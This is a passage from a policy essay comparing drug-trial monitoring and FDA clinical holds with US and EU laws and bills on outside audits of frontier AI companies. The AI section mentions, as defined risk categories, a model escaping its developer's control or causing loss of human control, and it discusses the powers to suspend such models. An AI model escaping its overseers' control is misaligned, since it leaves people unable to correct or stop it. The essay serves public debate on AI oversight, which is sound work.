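| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
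|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

If each of five looks used entirely new patients, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The actual chance is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a correction that requires very strong evidence early in a trial and less as the data build up. It uses the *z-score*, which measures the size of a difference relative to those luck typically produces. For a single look, the 5% threshold is a z-score of 1.96. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold at look *i* is 4.562 divided by the square root of *i*. The right-hand column, from the online textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, gives the probability that luck would produce a difference at least that large in either direction.

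| Look | Critical z-score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.562 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.226 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.634 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 2.281 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 2.040 | 0.0417 |

These thresholds bring the chance of a false alarm over all five looks back to 5%.

Take an invented trial with two equal groups, which will end after 500 deaths. The committee looks after every 100. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and the z-score is roughly the difference between the two death counts divided by the square root of their total. At the first look, 60 patients have died without the drug and 40 with it:

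z = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.00

At the first look, the result of 2.00 would lead a committee that used a threshold of 1.96 every time to stop and declare success, but the O'Brien-Fleming threshold is 4.562, so the trial continues. At the second look, the counts are 115 and 85, which gives 2.12, still below the threshold of 3.226. At the third, the counts are 174 and 126, which gives 2.77. That exceeds the threshold of 2.634, so the committee can recommend stopping because the drug works.

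To meet the rule, the drug group must have at least 46 fewer deaths than the control group. This lead is the same at all five looks at the data, because the threshold falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of deaths. With a single look at the end, a lead of 44 would be enough, so the four extra looks raise the required lead by only two deaths.

### Less proof for harm

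Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If a useless drug appears to work, doctors may give it to millions of people, so the evidence of benefit should be strong. But if a new drug appears to be killing people, continuing the trial until the harm is certain would expose more volunteers to it and gain little, since few doctors would prescribe it anyway.

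This reasoning is weaker for a treatment already in wide use. In May 2001, the committee monitoring two large trials of hormone therapy after menopause was convinced that neither would show a benefit for the heart. It let them continue because only an unequivocal result would change what doctors did. One of the trials stopped in July 2002, when the harms, including more breast cancer and heart disease, clearly outweighed the benefits.

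The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s tested drugs that were widely expected to help heart attack patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, and regulators had approved several drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats. Some doctors thought it unethical to withhold the drugs. The investigators proposed a statistical test for benefit only, but the monitoring committee added a threshold for harm.

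The committee also chose not to know which group was taking the drugs. In September 1988, 19 patients in one group had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 3 in the other. If the 19 were taking the drugs, this gap was wide enough to stop the trial for harm under the plan the committee had just approved, but the members decided to continue whichever group it was. By April 1989 the counts were 35 and 13. The committee then asked which group was which and learned that the 35 had been taking the drugs. It stopped testing two of the three drugs and continued with the third, which also proved harmful. This time, the trial allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding benefit.

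According to the University of Washington notes, hiding the labels makes a committee less objective, because members fall back on what they expected to see. External reviewers in other fields could do the same if a law limited what they know to keep them neutral.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and cardiologists hoped it would prevent heart attacks. The company's main trial gave torcetrapib and atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, to 7,533 patients, and atorvastatin alone to 7,534. Pfizer had hired the monitoring committee, as Berenson (2006) reported in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, but nobody inside the company could see the results. As late as a month before the trial ended, the committee had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop it, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising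 drugs* (2007). On 30 November 2006 the chief executive told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important advances against heart disease in decades.

The next day the committee held its monthly review. It counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others. The rough formula from the invented trial gives

z = (82 − 51) / √133 ≈ 2.69

Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 0.7% of the time. According to the Pink Sheet (2006), a trade newsletter, the committee had set its threshold for deaths at 1% in advance, so the result crossed it. The typical patient had been in the trial for about a year and a half of a planned four and a half years. An equally large gap in torcetrapib's favour would not have met the O'Brien-Fleming threshold at either of the first two of five looks at the data.

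Looking every month with a fixed 1% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to 6.4% over twenty equally spaced looks. About half of those false alarms would point to harm, so the committee was accepting a chance of perhaps 3% that it would stop a harmless drug.

Pfizer's senior executives discussed the recommendation at 8 a.m. on Saturday 2 December and decided within three hours to end the trial, losing the company's entire investment of nearly $1 billion. The FDA learned of the decision that afternoon, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2006). Pfizer could legally have rejected the advice, but it would then have been giving patients a drug that its own experts had linked to 31 extra deaths.

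The committee stopped the trial without knowing why the patients had died. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. This counts against the obvious explanation, that torcetrapib caused the deaths by raising blood pressure. Because patients were assigned to torcetrapib at random, the death counts were good evidence of harm whatever the mechanism. Reviewers of a collider's safety have no such counts, so they must rely on theory.

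### The clinical hold

Unlike a monitoring committee, which can only advise, the FDA can give orders. Before testing a new drug on people, the sponsor sends the FDA its safety assessment, an application containing the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin, whereas a reactor's builders must wait for the regulator's approval.

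The FDA objects to a trial by imposing a *clinical hold*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines this as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. Without a hold, the agency's comments on the plan are only advice. Under a hold, no new participants may receive the drug. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold* explains that patients already in the trial normally stop receiving the drug too, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

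The main ground for a hold is that volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The rule sets no numerical limit, because what is reasonable depends on the volunteer. A healthy volunteer testing a hay fever tablet should face almost no risk, but a patient with untreatable cancer might sensibly accept a large one.

The FDA can also impose a hold because the application contains too little information to assess the risk. An older FDA staff handbook, *Clinical Hold Decision*, describes the hold as the remedy when the agency "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a trial can proceed without unreasonable risk. The "cannot confirm" standard is close to Arvidsson's test, since a gap in the evidence is enough for a pause. For later and larger trials, the FDA may also object that the design clearly cannot answer the question.

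The regulation sets out how a hold begins and ends:

1. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor.
2. It can impose the hold by telephone, but must identify the studies affected and briefly explain why.
3. If it has not already done so, it must send a written explanation within 30 days.
4. The sponsor answers every issue the FDA has raised.
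5. The FDA has 30 days from receiving a complete answer to lift the hold or explain in writing why it remains.

A trial on hold cannot resume until the FDA says so, even if the agency misses its deadline. This reverses the default for a new trial, which can start if the FDA doesn't object. If the sponsor can't fix the problem that led to the hold, the FDA can terminate the application, normally after giving the sponsor a chance to respond.

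Holds are fairly common. Two FDA researchers, Lapteva and Pariser, found that the agency's drug centre put about 9% of the new applications it received in 2013 on hold. The length of holds is harder to establish, because trial applications are confidential and the public usually hears of a hold only when a company announces it. In autumn 2024, the FDA held Novavax's trials of a flu vaccine and a combined Covid and flu vaccine for less than four weeks after a report of nerve damage in one volunteer. Verve Therapeutics waited almost a year, from November 2022 to October 2023, before it could test a gene-editing treatment for high cholesterol in the United States. The FDA has 30 days to consider a sponsor's complete answer, so sponsors probably spend most of a long hold gathering evidence.

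### Public votes that do not bind

When a sponsor applies to sell a drug after its trials, the FDA can choose to consult an *advisory committee* of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. Like the reactor safeguards committee, they cannot bind the regulator. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult a committee or explain why it did not.

The FDA chooses and pays the members of its advisory committees. Federal law bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests unless the agency grants a waiver, which it must publish before the meeting. An industry representative may speak but not vote. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that, where the law allowed, the agency would stop appointing employees of the companies it regulates to these committees.

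Daval and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) compared advisory votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA then did. The FDA granted approval after 97% of favourable votes and about a third of unfavourable ones.

The best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, which clears a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit.

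On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial, taken alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. It then asked whether, given all the other evidence, that trial could reasonably serve as the main proof. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the fall in amyloid. It had not asked the committee to vote on whether the fall in amyloid met that standard. Three members resigned. Earlier drugs had given good reason for caution about indirect measures. The heart drugs of the 1980s had suppressed irregular beats and torcetrapib had raised good cholesterol, but both had killed patients.

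A reviewer's answer is of limited use if the agency can change the question afterwards. The committee also worked from a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen wrote together, so the company seeking approval helped frame the evidence. The public vote still gave other institutions a reason to judge the drug for themselves. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

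The FDA relies on these committees less than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted about 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs, though he left two months later. The committees that met that year had mixed influence. In May, cancer advisers voted five to four that the benefits of UroGen's bladder cancer treatment did not outweigh its risks, and the FDA approved it three weeks later. In July they voted against two combinations that included GSK's myeloma drug Blenrep. The FDA approved one in October, but for a narrower group of patients.

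The FDA also began convening "expert panels" outside the advisory committee rules. One panel discussed hormone therapy after menopause in July 2025 without taking a vote, and in November the agency announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from those drugs. When officials can choose a friendly panel for each question, the advice they get is much less independent than advice from a standing committee with published conflict-of-interest rules.

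### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Monitoring works in drug trials because the harm occurs a few patients at a time. Torcetrapib caused roughly one extra death for every 240 patients, and the committee needed 133 deaths in total to see the pattern. With a project that could kill millions at once, reviewers would have no earlier, smaller harm to learn from and no control group for comparison.

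A series of safe experiments also can't prove much, as with the colliders. If each experiment has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none in n experiments is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Being 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million per experiment would therefore take about three million experiments without a disaster.

A badly designed drug trial can harm several people before anyone has time to stop it. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, only minutes apart. All six were soon in intensive care with failing organs, though they survived. If the researchers had treated one volunteer and waited a day, they would probably have harmed only one. Regulators now expect a gap between doses for the first volunteers in such trials. Where a hazard grows with scale, a review law could require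 a similar staged start, as when the operators of Fermi 1 raised its power slowly, but this would not help if the first harmful step were already catastrophic.

A committee could still monitor smaller failures that might precede a disaster, such as a broken seal at a pathogen laboratory or a shutdown system that fails a test. Its charter would set in advance how many such failures trigger a pause, and the committee would receive the data directly. This works only for dangers that give warning signs, and only if someone has identified those signs correctly.

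The lower standard for harm also suits catastrophic-risk reviews, because a missed danger does more harm than a needless pause, and the difference is even greater for a catastrophe. Leaving the final decision to the sponsor is less suitable. Pfizer had a clear count of deaths, but a proponent with only a disputed probability could easily find reasons to continue. The clinical hold is the better model for that situation, because the regulator can stop the project over missing evidence and must tell the proponent what would allow it to resume.

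## AI audit laws and bills: what the outside auditor is asked to check

Since 2024, state and federal lawmakers have written several laws and bills that call for outside audits of AI companies. Most would have the auditor check whether a company kept its own commitments, which is a compliance audit. The FDA can halt a drug trial because the sponsor has not shown that it is safe, but no American statute gives officials the same power over an AI model. The table shows the status of each law or bill in early December 2026.

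| Law or bill | What the outsider checks | Kind of review | Can a bad result pause a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer met the act's requirements, including its own safety framework | Compliance audit | No | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever the client or another law requires | None required; they set rules for auditors | No | Law, with rules due in 2028 and 2029 |
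| Federal FRONTIER Act, large developers | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Compliance audit | No | Bill in House committee |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Whether safeguards are good enough for the benefits to outweigh the risk | Judgement of the risk itself | Only if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Bill in House committee |
| California Assure Act | Safety at major AI companies | Probably a compliance audit | Officials could stop training in an emergency | Bill introduced on 7 December 2026 |
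| EU Code of Practice | How the model performs in tests for dangerous abilities | New tests of the model | Only if the European Commission acts | In force |

### Three bills that lost their audits

California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt to require outside audits. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

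Wiener tried again with SB 53. In July 2025, his office described the bill as building on the "trust, but verify" approach of experts whom Newsom had convened (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), one version of SB 53 would have required an auditor to report each year on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, with the results sent to the Attorney General. The final law, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, has no such clause. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

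New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't require a third-party audit either, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outsider to check that they follow those practices.

### Illinois: did the developer follow its own rules?

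Illinois was the first state to require that check. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

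- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also hire an auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. No public body licenses the auditor or approves the choice, and a company that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different one the next year.

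The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make a long calculation very hard to check, though they are understandable for methods that rivals or spies would pay for. The act also mentions only materials, so an auditor who wanted to question staff or run the model might have to argue for it.

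The auditor mainly checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements. The act does not define "substantially". For example, a company might promise in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a virus, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 70%. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and that the model scored 65%, but is not asked to judge whether 70% is a sensible limit or whether the test measures anything useful. The company can also change the limit without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

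Two parts of the act could lead an auditor to check more. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real power, which is evidence of what Arvidsson calls credulity or neglect. The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. To decide whether a claim such as "this model adds little risk" was reasonable, an auditor would have to examine the evidence behind it, which would be a reliability review. But an auditor could just as easily note that nobody had complained about the company's statements and check nothing more. This narrower reading is more likely because the company pays the auditor.

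Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions and must explain them. The Attorney General is entitled only to the redacted copy, which is odd because no other official can enforce the act.

If the audit shows that a company broke its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Nobody can order the company to withdraw a model or stop training one. The act does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but that statement lists owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

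### California: rules for auditors nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither law requires anyone to have an audit.

The measure set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for recognising *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of its clients' control. An IVO may charge market rates, but not a fee that depends on its findings. The state can suspend an IVO that misrepresents its work or loses its independence.

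A company could hire an IVO for a genuine reliability review, since IVOs specialise in assessing risk. The law gives it one small reason to do so, which is that if someone later sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit carried out to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An earlier draft went further by having a seven-member commission write two sets of standards, one for obeying state law and a stricter one for good practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but they work for companies that will be the auditors' clients.

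Under the second law, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register, starting on 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules for registered auditors. They may not review a system that they helped to design or run. They may not assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had an important role in the work under audit during the previous 12 months. Staff may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but that rule was dropped, so they can apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

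The most useful clause in AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence or access. Readers can then tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But the report goes to the client, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can skip many of the detailed rules if they follow their profession's standards, which were written for company accounts.

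MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the two laws as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. The timing is awkward because Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California's register opens.

### The FRONTIER Act: two tiers of review

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It went to two House committees the same day and was still there in September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

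The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost as Illinois does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It also includes help with cyber weapons, and it covers any weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", whether or not that assistance is at an expert's level.

The lower tier covers frontier developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over the previous three years. Each would need an annual compliance audit, under rules copied largely from Illinois. The auditor would have a right of access to personnel, systems and documents, but would check only whether the company had followed its framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer pass the audit with a framework that commits it to very little.

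The upper tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These developers would each also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

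This asks much more than whether the company's safety assessment can be trusted. Take an invented model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone to kill a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is

10⁻³ × 10⁶ × $10⁷ = $10 billion

An IVO that expected the model to bring $50 billion of benefits would have to call its risk acceptable, despite an expected death toll of 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The verdict depends on guesses, as it would have with Posner's proposed research board, but here a private firm would make them for the company that hired it.

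The procedure is better than the test. It would work like this:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weakness.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of the report, the company sends the main findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
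5. If new evidence undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days.
6. If the IVO concludes that a model's poor safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for a company to soften the wording first, as Schiphol and the Dutch infrastructure ministry allegedly did with their reviewers. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary would decide, by regulation, when a company must take corrective action, because the bill itself does not directly require companies to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

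An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have unacceptable safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the company had failed to act, so it would have good reason to put doubts in writing. Victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would do the work without some such protection, because one lawsuit after a catastrophe could ruin them, but it leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its licence.

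### The power to suspend a model

The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this means the risk must exist now but the disaster could be years away, so the Secretary could act on a modest probability of harm. A company would surely argue that "imminent" must mean more than this, and a court might agree.

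An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a *provisional order*. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
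4. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a *final order* before the provisional one ends, with a written finding and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The suspension stays in force meanwhile unless the court lifts it.

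Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The order would normally also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so that a company could not escape it by making a close copy.

The pause is well designed because each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those conditions, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. The researchers whose pathogen studies the NIH suspended in 2025 had no comparable safeguards.

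The appeal process is weaker. Until the Secretary replaced a provisional order with a final one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose the use of its main product for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The official who issued the order would also decide the outcome of the hearing. The need for speed justifies some of this, since a full trial would take too long if a model was helping someone build a weapon.

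A bigger gap is that the Secretary has to find a risk, and doubt about the safety assessment is not enough. If an IVO reported that a company's tests were too poor to show whether its model is dangerous, the Commerce Secretary would have no basis for an order, and the model would stay in use. The FDA could put a drug trial on hold for the same reason. The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary, whose department promotes American business, chose not to act, nobody else in the federal government could do so on that ground.

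### Federal preemption and the Assure Act

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers regarding third-party audits, incident reporting, and openness about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the FRONTIER Act's targets.

The federal bill would require a tougher review of the largest companies than Illinois does, but it would exempt some smaller ones that Illinois covers. For example, a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill. Developers would have a single set of rules to follow, but a state could no longer protect the public by trying stricter rules when Congress is slow to act.

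On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors. The bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that, in an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model.

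The bill's full name suggests compliance audits, which check against set standards. The emergency power matters more because a trained model can be stolen, or can cause harm inside the company, before any customer uses it, so a state that can act only at release may act too late. Legislators could strengthen the bill by letting an auditor's finding of serious gaps in the evidence trigger a temporary stop.

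The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the bill line by line and strongly endorses it in *RTFB*. He thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what that law should have been, though he expects the drafters to fix some technical faults. He also supports SB 27, a much more aggressive bill introduced the same day. It would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and might eventually limit how fast models improve. He admits he would not have backed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly.

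Both bills still have to pass the legislature, and a new governor takes office in January. Congress could also override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes a possible conflict with the Great American AI Act. That discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which has not been formally introduced, would for three years block state laws on the development of AI models.

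### Europe: outside testers, with two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this group. The Act itself doesn't require an outside evaluation, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

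A company that has signed must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions. The company does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. It also does not need them if it looked early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

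The first exception relies on the company's own judgement that two models are alike. If that judgement is wrong, the company skips the outside testing that might have revealed the mistake. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could avoid outside testing by setting demanding terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied.

These evaluators test the model but are not asked to judge the company's argument that it is safe, so their work is neither a compliance audit nor a reliability review. Their results do give readers evidence that does not come from the company's own staff. The company includes the results in a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

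Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But an adverse result from an outside evaluator has no automatic effect, and the model stays on sale unless the Commission intervenes.

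### Are there enough auditors, and what would they audit against?

Business groups opposed to AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They complained that it lacked agreed procedures, rules of conduct and enough people for such complex work. They had an interest in saying so, since their members would be audited, but the laws support their claim. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though no such standards yet exist for judging whether an AI model is safe. The European exception for companies that can find no evaluator suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

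The committee's staff concluded that California had failed to pass an audit requirement mainly because nobody had settled who may conduct audits and by what standards. Supporters of SB 813 and AB 1405 wanted to settle those questions first. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, argued that the state should set the goals and let qualified private experts check whether companies meet them. Waiting to require audits has a drawback when a hazard is moving fast, because people rarely train for a profession until someone has to pay for their work, though it may be the right order for ordinary software. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act would start the duty to retain an IVO a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work.

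A compliance auditor can work without the missing standards by checking the company against its own framework. A reviewer judging whether a safety argument is sound does not need a checklist either, but must know enough to find any flaws. Few people outside the companies have that knowledge, and many of those who do have worked for the companies or hope to.

Some developers now want stricter rules than legislators have passed. In 2024 Anthropic supported third-party testing but thought it too early to say what the standards should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that regulators should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. At the same time, Anthropic published a proposal for an independent evaluator to see the unredacted version of a company's latest risk report and publish a review of it. The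 review would cover the report's rigour, whether its redactions were justified, and any major claim the evaluator disputed. Such a review would be very close to a reliability review, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already done similar work by agreement with developers. Anthropic would gain if its competitors had to bear the same costs, but that does not make the proposal worse.

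The most serious criticism is that a weak audit may do more harm than none. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and an independent adviser, and both made it easier to believe that somebody had checked its safety. A company that passes an Illinois audit can tell its customers so, and few of them will know that the auditor did not assess whether the model was safe. California at least requires its agency to state that registering an auditor is not an endorsement. Illinois could borrow the clause in AB 1405 that makes auditors list what they did not assess, and require companies to include that list in the public summary.

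The way auditors are paid can also bias them. Illinois, California and, for its compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act all forbid fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a similar incentive to please the developer, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this incentive matters. Anthropic's proposal mentions government grants or a shared fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California has set up such a fund, and the FRONTIER Act would leave each developer to hire its own reviewer.

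## Reviews of AI companies' risk reports: what outsiders found and could not see

Illinois will first require an audit in 2028, and the auditor will not have to judge whether a company's safety argument is sound. The non-profit METR has been making such judgments by agreement since 2025, and published five reviews of Anthropic's safety assessments in about a year. These resemble the National Research Council's reviews of the Kansas laboratory, except that Anthropic decides whether a review happens, what the reviewers see and how much of the evidence they can publish.

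### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must identify ways the company's models could lead to a catastrophe, give evidence of what the models can do and tend to do, describe the safeguards, and assess the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

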